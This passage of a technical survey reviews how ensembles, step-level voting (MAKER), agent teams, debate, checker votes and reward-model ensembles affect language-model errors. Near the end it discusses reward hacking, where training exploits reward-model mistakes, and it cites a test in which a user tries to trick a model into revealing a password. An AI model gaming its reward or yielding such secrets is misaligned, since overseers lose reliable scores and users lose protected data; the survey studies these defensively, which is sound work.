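A mixture-of-agents replaces the vote with a model that reads all the drafts. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had six open models draft responses to 805 everyday instructions from the AlpacaEval 2.0 test. Each model then read all six drafts and wrote a new one, and an aggregator combined the new drafts into the final response. A GPT-4 model compared each final response with one by GPT-4 and preferred the combined response 65.1% of the time, after adjusting for length. GPT-4o, then the leading single model, scored 57.5%.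 These scores measure preference, so they do not show how many errors the method removed.

Variety among models seemed to help in a simpler version with one round of drafts, where six different models scored 61.3% and six drafts from one model scored 56.7%. Li and colleagues got the opposite result when they repeated the comparison with all six drafts from WizardLM-2-8x22B, the strongest of the six models. This method, which they call Self-MoA, scored 65.7%, against 59.1% for the mixture.

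The choice of model probably explains the conflict. Li and colleagues suspected that the original comparison had used a weaker model for the repeated drafts. Another result from Wang and colleagues supports this suspicion. When they tested each model as the source of drafts, Qwen1.5-110B scored 56.7%, the same as in the original comparison, and WizardLM scored 63.8%, better than the mixture of six.

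Despite its name, Self-MoA can use more than one model. In the comparison on everyday instructions, WizardLM generated the drafts and Qwen1.5-110B produced the final response. The result supports taking all the drafts from the model that produces the best ones, but it does not rule out a benefit from using a second model.

Li and colleagues then tested over 70 combinations of models and randomness settings on knowledge, code and mathematics questions. Final answers tended to be better when the drafts were more accurate on average or more varied, but accuracy had the stronger association on all three tests. When they combined the three tests into one, the best mixture of the specialists scored 60.0%, and combining six drafts from the best all-round model scored 59.7%. Sending each test to its specialist scored higher, at 61.7%, and takes one model call per question instead of seven.

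Chen tested the case most favorable to mixing, in which the members are about equally good. Six models scored between 74% and 86.5% on a difficult multiple-choice test. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated answers from the best model. By the formula for the effective number of votes, three answers from different models are worth about 1.6 independent votes, while three from the best model are worth about 1.15.

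With three answers on each side, the mixture was 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average. Chen tried 60 ways of dividing the data, and the mixture gained 1 to 5 points in every one. On MATH-500, where the models' errors were more correlated, the gain was 2.0 points and not statistically significant. An accuracy range of 12 points is also a loose definition of equal quality. The result supports mixing in one setting and does not contradict Li and colleagues' finding that the harm from weak drafts outweighs the benefit of variety.

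### Choosing members by their errors

If errors were independent, the best group of a given size would contain the most accurate models, as Turkmen and colleagues prove for yes-or-no questions. When errors are correlated, a less accurate model can help the group more than a more accurate one if it is right where the others are wrong. Their method starts with the most accurate model, then repeatedly adds the one whose answers provide the most new information about the correct answer, given the answers of the models already chosen.

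They tested this by having 12 models judge medical statements true or false. The five models chosen this way had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. The best single model had an error rate of about 16.9%, so making five times as many model calls removed roughly one error in thirty. In one run, the third model the method added was Qwen3-235B, which was fairly accurate and came from a family not already in the ensemble. Another method put more weight on avoiding similar answers. The second and third models it added were only 66% and 67% accurate, and its error rate leveled off at about 17.3%.

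Turkmen and colleagues replaced majority voting with a rule that picks, for each pattern of responses, the answer that was most often correct in labeled examples. This lets a reliable minority override the majority. But 12 models can produce 4,096 patterns of yes-or-no answers, and many were too rare to estimate well which answer was usually correct, so the error rate rose again as more models were added.

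They also calculated how far adding models could help in a Gaussian copula. If every model has accuracy a and every pair of hidden scores has correlation r, the error rate can never fall below:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a)/√r)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below x. With an accuracy of 80% and a correlation of 0.55, close to the average for the medical questions, the limit is 12.8%. Even an unlimited number of such models would remove only about a third of a single model's errors.

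Larger gains have come from learning which answers to trust. Bugaud trained a program to score candidate answers using how many models and model families supported each one and how accurate those models were. On questions not used in training, it beat the best single model by 1.1 percentage points on VQAv2, 3.6 on TextVQA and 2.2 on GQA. The method requires labeled examples of the same kind of question, and all 17 models still have to answer every question.

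Choosing drafts that complement one another can also help a mixture-of-agents. In *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026), choosing drafts this way instead of taking them all from the best model raised accuracy from 38.0% to 49.8% on one task and from 78.6% to 81.2% on another. Mixing models also helps when a system can test their outputs. In *DEI* (2026), an evolutionary search that keeps the best candidates found so far, different models working together did better than copies of one model with the same number of calls.

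Mixing therefore helps mainly when the models are similarly accurate and their errors overlap less than those in repeated answers from the best model, or when a method better than a simple vote can pick out the right answer. A developer can check this before building anything by giving every model the same labeled questions. If the best model's error rate is barely above β, no vote, router or cascade can help much. On MATH-500 the difference was 11 percentage points, which left room for improvement but does not show how much a real method could gain. A developer who uses those questions to choose the group needs a second set to confirm the gain, and should also compare the group with the best single model given the same budget for repeated answers.

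## A million-step task with a vote at every step

A vote among models settles one question, but a longer task is often a chain of steps, and a single mistake can spoil it. If each of s steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all of them succeed with probability pˢ. With a 1% error rate per step, the first failure comes at step 100 on average, and only 37% of attempts complete 100 steps without an error.

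Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned this around to ask how many steps a model can take before its chance of a perfect record falls to t. The answer is:

ln(t) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, that rises to 693 steps. An even chance of completing a million steps without an error requires an error rate of about one in 1.5 million per step.

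The models that Sinha and colleagues tested did worse than a constant error rate would suggest. They gave each model a list of words, each with a number, then asked it to keep a running total of the numbers as the words arrived one at a time. Qwen3-32B, answering without reasoning first, was almost always right on the first word, but within 15 words it had made a mistake in more than half the trials. One cause was the models' own earlier mistakes. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the conversation, the models got later steps wrong more often. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering did not.

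### How MAKER works

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, describe a system called MAKER that votes on every step. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Shojaee and colleagues had found earlier in 2025 that leading models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but failed completely as more were added. MAKER solved it with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, and made no mistakes.

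The system has three parts:

1. Each call to the language model covers one move. The model receives the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns the next move and the new position. It never sees the rest of the history, so earlier confusion cannot carry over.
2. The system samples answers to the same step until one answer has k more votes than any other. The winning position goes into the next call.
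3. The system discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, and samples again. A position that does not list each of the 20 disks exactly once counts as wrongly formatted.

The full run used the small model gpt-4.1-mini for every call. In Meyerson and colleagues' tests, its error rate per step was similar to that of more advanced models, and it cost much less. The run cost about $3,500, according to zby's *Ingest* notes on the paper.

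### Why a lead of three is enough

Suppose a step has only two possible answers, the right one with probability p and a wrong one with probability 1 − p. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, and its probability is pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ. Now swap every vote. The wrong answer wins by k, and the probability is pʷ(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second, whatever w is, so these are the odds that the right answer wins. As a probability:

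P(step is right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With an error rate of one in 1,000, each extra vote in the winning answer's lead makes a wrong decision about 1,000 times less likely. The table applies this to the 20-disk puzzle.

| Required lead (k) | Expected wrong steps | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1,049 | practically none |
| 2 | 1.05 | 35% |
| 3 | 0.001 | 99.9% |

Requiring a lead of three votes leaves about a one in 950 chance of any mistake in the whole task. It usually takes only three votes, because the first three nearly always agree. A majority of three uses almost the same number of votes, but it accepts an answer that wins two to one. It would make about three wrong decisions over the task and finish without a mistake only 4% of the time. MAKER takes extra votes only on the few steps where the answers differ.

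The required lead grows slowly with the length of the task. The chance of any mistake in s steps is at most s × ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ, so keeping it below δ requires:

k ≥ ln(s/δ) / ln(p/(1 − p))

At an error rate of one in 1,000, making a task a thousand times longer raises the required lead by only one vote. A less accurate model needs a larger lead for the same reliability. With a 10% error rate, a 95% chance of completing the 20-disk puzzle requires a lead of eight votes, which takes about ten votes per step.

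### Voting on steps and voting on whole solutions

Self-consistency, which takes a majority vote on the final answers of complete solutions, fails on long chains of steps because complete solutions are almost never right. With an error rate of one in 1,000 per step, 37% of 1,000-step solutions contain no mistake, but only about one in 22,000 of 10,000-step solutions do. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting on running totals only marginally increased the number of steps a model could handle.

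Meyerson and colleagues work out the cost for any number of steps per call, m. If generating one step costs c, the whole task costs about:

csk / (pᵐ⁻¹(2p − 1))

The exponent makes long calls expensive. For the same k and a one-in-1,000 error rate, 100-step calls cost about 10% more than one-step calls, and 10,000-step calls cost about 22,000 times as much. The formula assumes that a model is as accurate late in a long response as at the start. The models that Sinha and colleagues tested without reasoning became less accurate as they went on, so the formula underestimates the cost of long calls for those models.

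### Were the errors independent?

These calculations all assume that errors on the same step are independent. Meyerson and colleagues checked this before the full run by running gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 random steps. No step had an error both times. With an error rate of around one in 1,000, however, each run would contain only about ten errors. Even if one error in five tended to recur, there would be an 11% chance of seeing no repeats. The test rules out errors that usually recur, but it is too small to detect a few unusually hard steps.

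If errors were independent, the first two answers would both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. Meyerson and colleagues counted many more of these double errors when they accepted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding both kinds of reply removed some of the double errors. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, but they were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate and helped mainly by reducing shared errors. In one discarded reply, the model overlooked that disk 2 was underneath disk 1, concluded that three moves were legal when there should have been only one according to the instructions, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the length limit.

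Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. At least eight of the first 17 votes must have been wrong, which would almost never happen in a million steps if every vote had a one-in-1,000 chance of error. The model repeatedly treated disk 14, the bottom disk on one peg, as the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. Some replies put disk 13 at the start of that peg's list and others put it at the end. MAKER only counts identical answers together, so the votes for this mistake were split between two candidates, which helped the correct answer win. Both wrong positions also had a larger disk on top of a smaller one, so a few lines of code that checked the rules could have rejected them without a vote.

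MAKER made no mistakes in 1,048,575 steps, which shows with 95% confidence that its error rate per step was below about three in a million. That bound is too loose to confirm the predicted rate of one in a billion. Meyerson and colleagues note that a single step with an abnormally high error rate can make a long task fail, and they suggest rewording the prompt between samples to make the errors less alike.

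### A shorter puzzle that defeats the vote

Repeated sampling converges on a model's most likely answer, so adding votes doesn't fix a step that the model usually gets wrong. Suppose that on one step of a chain, the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer otherwise. Even if every other step is perfect, the chain succeeds 40% of the time with a single sample, 23% when the winning answer must lead by three votes, and 2% when it must lead by ten.

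Steps that are right only slightly more often than wrong need many votes. For a fixed number of votes n among M possible answers, *Odds Law* (2026) bounds the chance of a wrong decision at (M − 1)exp(−nθ²/2), where θ is the difference in probability between the right answer and its closest rival. By this bound, halving the difference quadruples the number of votes needed.

Pushkin and Abbé found such steps in Checkers Jumping (*LEAD*, 2026). The puzzle has n red and n blue checkers in a row, with one empty cell between the colors, and the two groups must swap places by sliding and jumping. With 12 checkers of each color, it takes 168 moves. Pushkin and Abbé supplied the strategy, used one call per move, and added a vote that required a lead of three. The table gives the percentage of 50 attempts that solved the puzzle. LEAD is their own method.

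| Model | Checkers per color | Moves | No vote | Vote at each step | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |

Voting helped a lot on some versions of the puzzle and not at all on others. GPT-5.2 with voting never solved the puzzle with 15 checkers of each color but nearly always solved the longer one with 16, so length does not explain the pattern. Most steps had almost no errors, while a few had error rates above 50%. On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step.

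On the hardest steps that Pushkin and Abbé inspected, the models mostly miscounted a long row of identical checkers. o4-mini tended to leave out a checker, and GPT-5.2 tended to add one. Disks in the Towers of Hanoi have numbers, which probably makes them easier to copy correctly. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers but did not test this.

Their comparison also left out the third part of MAKER. A format check like the one for the 20 disks would have rejected any board with the wrong number of checkers, the most common mistake on those steps. The experiment therefore shows that voting alone fails on this puzzle, but not whether all of MAKER would. Such a check requires knowing something about valid answers, which is easier in a puzzle than in most work.

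LEAD first takes ordinary votes and accepts the answer if they are unanimous. If they are not, the model writes out the next eight moves, starting from the current position and also from the one before it. Each of these sequences counts as one vote on the disputed move. On the hardest step of the 15-checker puzzle, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started at that step, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier. In the cases in the table, LEAD used about four to six times as many tokens as ordinary voting at each step.

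Unanimous votes were sometimes wrong as well. With 17 checkers of each color, GPT-5.2's votes agreed on wrong answers so often that Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of initial votes from 17 to 70. The hard steps mostly differed from model to model, so a vote among several models might get them right, but they did not test this.

### Work without a supplied strategy

Both puzzles came with a complete strategy, so the models only had to carry it out. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026), a study of how AI agents fail on long tasks, describes a different kind of mistake, in which an agent commits to part of a plan that looks sensible at the time but ruins the task later, when there are fewer ways to recover. A vote at each step offers little protection against this, because every sample may favor the same step that looks sensible.

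Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt at letting the model decide how to divide the task. In a more general version of MAKER, the model uses separate calls to propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, solve the pieces, and vote on the proposals and solutions. With enough votes, it solved every five-digit multiplication problem in their test and 95% of the six-digit ones. These are still arithmetic problems, which have a standard way to divide the work and one right answer.

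The method is also limited because it counts votes by exact matching. Two correct samples of the same Hanoi move are identical, but two good paragraphs or programs almost never are. Meyerson and colleagues suggest having a language model judge whether two answers mean the same thing. The vote counter would then make mistakes too, and von Neumann showed that an unreliable vote counter limits the reliability of the whole system.

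### Single models on long tasks

MAKER's case for voting starts from the premise that a single model goes wrong after at most a few hundred steps. That limit was too low for some tasks even when the paper appeared. Two months earlier, Sinha and colleagues had reported that GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers from their word list in one response with at least 80% accuracy, which is about one error in 10,000 steps if errors came at a constant rate. The next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, reached 432 numbers. Addition is easier than the Towers of Hanoi in one respect, since the numbers can be added in any order.

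The failures on the Towers of Hanoi may also have come from an accumulation of small random errors rather than from faulty reasoning. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports that when models wrote out the first moves of a ten-disk version with shuffled labels, the drop in accuracy fitted this explanation. Pushkin and Abbé note that models that could not write out every move of such puzzles could still write a short program that did. For this task, the best single alternative is therefore one call that writes a program, which would cost far less than three million calls. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that code can solve the puzzle and use the puzzle only to test long execution.

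The usual measure of AI performance on practical work is the time a task would take a person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of software task that a model completes half the time. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated three hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The Opus estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from five to 66 hours.

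Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a poor guide to reliability. By the chain formula, if failures came at a constant rate, a model with a 50% chance of finishing a 12-hour task would have a 99% chance only on tasks of about ten minutes or less.

Real tasks do not seem to follow that formula closely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If doubling the length doubled the number of chances to fail, the second figure would be 0.46², or 21%. Agents may be noticing and repairing some of their mistakes, which MAKER could not do once a vote had settled a step. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would also produce this pattern, because agents would complete most of the easy ones at either length.

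Progress has been slower where nobody can check the result automatically. For its November 2026 update, METR had models design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Voting at each step would be hard to apply to such a task because it has no agreed list of steps and no single right answer for the votes to converge on.

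## Teams of AI agents with different roles

Developers often split longer jobs, such as writing a program or researching a company, among several AI agents. An agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools such as a web browser and choosing each step based on the last result. In a typical team, a planner breaks the job into parts, a worker carries them out, and a reviewer checks the result and can send it back.

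A team made up of a planner, a worker and a reviewer is not an ensemble in the classic sense, because the planner and the worker do different jobs. The worker takes its instructions from the plan, so any mistake in the plan is passed on to the worker. Only the reviewer adds redundancy, because judging whether the work is right repeats part of the worker's task.

### How many errors a reviewer removes

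Suppose a worker errs on 10% of tasks and a reviewer independently misses 20% of those errors. If the worker fixes everything the reviewer finds, 2% of tasks still contain an error.

Now suppose that half of the worker's errors come from a misconception that the reviewer shares. The reviewer misses all of these (5% of tasks) and a fifth of the rest (1%), so 6% of tasks still contain an error. A developer who tested the reviewer beforehand on planted mistakes unrelated to the misconception would measure a miss rate of only 20%, even though the reviewer misses 60% of this worker's errors.

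A second reviewer with the same misconception would lower the error rate from 6% to 5.2%, and adding more such reviewers could never bring it below 5%. If all misses were independent, the second reviewer would lower the rate from 2% to 0.4%. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that shared errors look like corroboration, since every agent reaches the same conclusion and none reports a problem. It recommends adding checks that work differently, such as human review or fixed rules.

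Reviewers also object to correct work. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of correct results, and the worker makes half of those wrong while revising them, this adds errors on 4.5% of tasks. The total error rate is then 6.5% with independent misses and 10.5% with the shared misconception, and the second rate is worse than having no reviewer.

The errors a reviewer can catch also depend on what it compares the work against. If the planner misunderstands 5% of requests and the reviewer checks only whether the work follows the plan, even a perfect reviewer leaves those 5% wrong.

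### Where agent teams go wrong

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted the failures of agent teams into 14 types. They developed the list from 150 transcripts, on which expert annotators agreed closely, and published more than 1,600 labeled transcripts from seven software frameworks. The types fall into three categories:

- System design issues, such as an agent disobeying the task specification.
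- Misalignment between agents, such as ignoring another agent's input or failing to ask for clarification.
- Failures of verification, such as inadequate checking of the output.

More or better reviewers could help with the third category. The second arises because there are several agents in the first place.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example of poor verification among agents that worked in sequence to estimate probabilities. The later agents settled on confident estimates without checking whether the evidence passed to them had any substance.

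The 14 types do not cover every failure seen in practice. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) lists 65 types, drawn from published research and from problems recorded on GitHub, where developers share code. About two-thirds of the failures belonged to types with no counterpart among the 14. In the systems that Cemri and colleagues studied, the agents also shared a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds failures that occur when agents act for different people and hold private information, such as never discovering that another agent has a needed ability.

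### Teams and single agents on the same tasks

These lists show how teams fail but not whether a single agent would have done better. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested this directly with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent agents work alone, and the system joins their outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote.
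- In a centralized team, an orchestrator hands out the work and checks what comes back.
- In a decentralized team, the agents discuss the task until they reach a consensus.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets agents talk to one another.

All five arrangements had the same tools and prompts and an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, so a single agent could take more rounds than each member of a team. The table gives average success rates in percent for three of them.

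| Task | Single agent | Independent agents | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| Command-line work | 34 | 35 | 28 |
| Software repair | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 56 | 62 |

The largest gain came on financial analysis, where one agent could read company filings while others looked at news and operations. The largest losses came in Minecraft, a video game in which the agents had to craft items. A single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the blocks into place and crafted it. A centralized team split the recipe, inventory and crafting among three agents, although only the crafting was necessary. Decentralized teams had the best results on web research (35%) and office tasks (66%), but also did much worse than a single agent in Minecraft (33%).

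The first version of the study left out software repair and command-line work. In their summary of that version, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (2026), Kim and Liu concluded that teams perform much better on tasks whose parts can run in parallel and worse on sequential ones. Teams showed little or no benefit on the two missing tasks when a later version added them, but each model attempted only 20 examples of each, too few for small differences to mean much.

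The budgets may also have been less equal than intended, to the teams' advantage. On average, centralized teams succeeded about as often as single agents but had only a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar comparison on questions that require combining several facts. When allowed the same amount of reasoning, a single agent matched or beat five team designs, including debate and an ensemble, except when the single agent could no longer make good use of the text in its context.

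### How errors spread between agents

Kim and colleagues used the tokens in agents' transcripts to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. They calculated an error growth factor of 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralized teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralized ones. The teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single agent. Once the researchers accounted for other differences between the teams, such as efficiency, the growth factor did not help to predict success.

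The independent agents are also a poor test of redundancy, because the system never compared their answers. A vote might have removed some of the errors that reached the output.

Agents working alone left out information they had already found in roughly 16% to 25% of cases, and an orchestrator reduced this to 8%. But teams also made mistakes that a single agent cannot make, such as misreading one another's messages. These coordination failures occurred in 1.8% of cases in centralized teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated communication rules.

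Communication also uses up the budget. A single agent took about seven turns per task, while a hybrid team took 44. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which doubling the size of a team roughly triples the number of turns, leaving less reasoning for each turn. They expected this to become a serious limit beyond three or four agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a larger efficient size in app development, where token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. That result does not show that teams of eight made fewer mistakes.

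Kim and colleagues also proposed a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The rule fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and task on the two added benchmarks, but the evidence for it is mixed. Decentralized teams outperformed single agents on office tasks, even though the single agents already completed 63% of them, and centralized teams did worse than single agents on command-line tasks, despite the single agents being below the threshold. The effect behind the rule was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers accounted for correlations between results on the same benchmark.

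### Why discussion can cancel the benefit of voting

Discussion lets agents correct one another, but it also makes their errors more alike. Suppose five agents each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, independently of one another. Their majority vote is right 68% of the time. If they instead discuss each question until they all agree, and each agent is still right 60% of the time, the vote is also right only 60% of the time because they all make the same errors.

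Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, proved that discussion leaves the agents' average accuracy unchanged in a simple model of debate. Each agent's belief works like an urn of colored balls, with one color for each answer. The agent draws a ball to choose its answer, then adds a ball for every answer it sees. If the urn holds six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, and the agent sees one answer from a peer with the same beliefs, its expected share of right balls becomes:

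0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6

The share may go up or down in a particular debate but stays the same on average, which makes it a martingale. This result depends on the assumption that agents only count answers, so a sound argument is no more persuasive than a bad one. Supporters of debate would reject that assumption.

Experiments by Choi and colleagues show how far real models depart from this. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven tests. They voted either immediately or after reading one another's answers and revising their own. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

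| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5 | 67.6 |

Voting without debate did best on average for both models. For Qwen, the advantage over two rounds of debate came entirely from an arithmetic test, where voting alone was right 99% of the time and debate lowered this to 76%. On the other six tests, both methods averaged about 73%. For Llama, voting alone still led by about 2.5 percentage points without the arithmetic test.

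Debate was more accurate than voting in some cases. Agents instructed to act as a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer answered 84.2% of medical questions correctly after two rounds of debate, compared with 82.4% by voting. On grade-school math, with different roles, debate scored 80.3% and voting scored 93.7%.

Choi and colleagues also tested a version of debate in which agents never abandoned a correct answer. Qwen's average after five rounds rose to 82.9%, well above the plain vote. This method is unusable in practice because it requires knowing the correct answers, but it shows how much accuracy debate loses when agents persuade one another to give up correct answers. A practical substitute, in which agents kept any answer that matched the majority, scored up to 76.3% but did not beat the plain vote.

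Fortuna and Bertalanič found a much larger benefit from letting agents revise their answers. On grade-school math, two rounds of revision raised the accuracy of five agents from 34% to 62%. The gain hardly depended on how many other agents' answers each agent saw. It was 26.5 percentage points with one other agent and 26.6 points with 29. Much of the gain probably came from the chance to reason before answering, which the original prompts had not given most of the models. On rough numerical estimates, which have few steps to check, revision made almost no difference.

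### Checkers that trigger a new attempt

A system can keep the benefits of review without a discussion by having several checkers vote separately and discarding anything they reject. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) describes a method in which a language model writes a response and n checkers each approve or disapprove of it. If fewer than k approve, the model starts again from scratch. The checkers don't share their opinions with one another or their objections with the model.

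The formula for a single unreliable checker also gives the share of accepted responses that are bad. The chance of accepting a response, good or bad, is now the chance that it gets at least k approvals.

Watts and Sokol tested the method on two tasks. In the first, GPT-4o-mini solved a math problem, and a user then insisted on a wrong answer. The model ended up with a wrong answer 62% of the time. With six checkers, 15.6% of accepted answers were wrong, at 6.6 times the cost of a single response. In the second task, a user tried to trick an older model into revealing a password. The failure rate fell from 22% to 3.2%. Watts and Sokol give the threshold as four approvals, but their reported predictions match the formula only with a threshold of three. With four, the formula predicts failure rates of about 4% and 0.4%.

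They also proved that the failure rate can fall exponentially as spending on checkers rises, assuming that the response with the highest approval rate is safe. Suppose checkers approve of the best response 95% of the time and of every other response at most 80% of the time, and the system requires 90% approval. A response with an 80% approval rate passes at most 2.5% of the time with 100 checkers and at most 0.07% with 200, while the best response passes more reliably as the number of checkers grows.

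Like other checking methods, this one can work even when bad responses outnumber good ones. It also suits open-ended writing because responses don't need to match. But if the response the checkers favor most is unsafe, adding checkers and raising the threshold eventually selects that response every time. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that the large number of possible responses makes it impossible to guarantee that the most favored one is safe.

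The paper estimates that reducing the failure rate to one in a trillion would cost about 109 times as much as a single response on the math task and 160 times as much on the password task. The password estimate rests on 50 sampled responses. A bad response that the model gives 1% of the time has a 61% chance of being absent from a sample that size. If the checkers rated it as highly as the good responses, the failure rate would stay near 1% regardless of the estimate.

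### Auditing the point where agents disagree

Another approach keeps all the agents' answers and examines why they differ. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a program splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges steps that mean the same thing, producing a tree that splits wherever the agents' reasoning diverges. At each split, a language model called the auditor reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch, then chooses the better-supported branch.

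An auditor may favor a branch just because more agents took it. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues trained their auditor on examples in which the number of agents behind a branch was not a reliable guide to whether it was correct.

When added to four existing team designs that used small models, the auditor was on average about 3 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. On grade-school math, it chose the right answer in 65% of cases where the majority was wrong but some agent was right. It also overturned 2.7% of correct majorities. If the majority is right on 84% of questions, these mistakes lower accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, so the auditor only helps if the majority is wrong but some agent is right on at least 3.5% of questions.

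Part of the auditor's advantage over the vote may come from its training on examples with known answers, which the vote didn't use. But examining only the disagreements also seems to help. A language model that read all the reasoning was on average no better than a vote, and it used 1,762 tokens per question compared with the auditor's 973.

The gains were smaller with stronger models. On grade-school math, the auditor raised the accuracy of debating agents from 75.8% to 79.5% with a small Llama model, but only from 93.6% to 94.1% with Qwen-7B. When all the agents make the same mistake in the same way, the tree has no branch at that step, so the auditor has nothing to compare.

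## Reward-model ensembles and layered safety techniques

The reviewers and auditors in agent teams check work after a model has produced it. Developers also use automatic judges during training, which pushes the model toward whatever the judges score highly. Errors that the judges share are more dangerous in this setting, because training makes answers that exploit them more common.

### Training against a reward model

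To train a reward model, a network that scores another model's answers, developers usually collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and have people choose the better answer in each pair. If the network scores two answers r₁ and r₂, the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers the first is:

1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

A lead of two points therefore corresponds to a probability of 88%.

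Developers use a reward model's scores in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Answer quality usually improves at first, but with stronger optimization it can decline while the score keeps rising, because the reward model overrates some answers and optimization favors those answers. Researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking.

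An ensemble of reward models might prevent this, since an answer that one member overrates may get a low score from the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores:

- Take the mean.
- Take the minimum.
- Take the mean and subtract a penalty for disagreement, equal to the variance of the scores times a constant.

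Suppose five reward models score one answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all score another answer 1.5. The first answer has the higher mean, 2 to 1.5, because of a single high score. Using the minimum ranks the second answer higher, 1.5 to 1. Subtracting 0.5 times the variance from the mean also ranks the second higher, because the first answer's scores have a variance of 4, which reduces its total to zero. But if all five models had mistakenly given the first answer a 6, it would win under all three rules.

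Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. It labeled the training data for five much smaller reward models, which differed only in their random seeds, and it also measured the quality of the final answers. In some tests, the researchers made a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement among people.

With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles raised the final quality score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model, and by up to about 75% when some labels were wrong. With wrong labels, averaging the models' scores still led to overoptimization, but taking the minimum score or penalizing disagreement did not. In reinforcement learning, these two methods prevented overoptimization only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which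 noticeably lowered quality.

These tests may have favored ensembles, because the wrong labels were random. People's preferences can also be wrong in consistent ways, for example by favoring longer answers, and every reward model trained on them could learn the same bias.

### What separate pretraining adds

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on people's choices. They used five different random seeds for pretraining, the long first stage in which a network learns from general text, to produce five networks of each size. They then made five reward models from each network.

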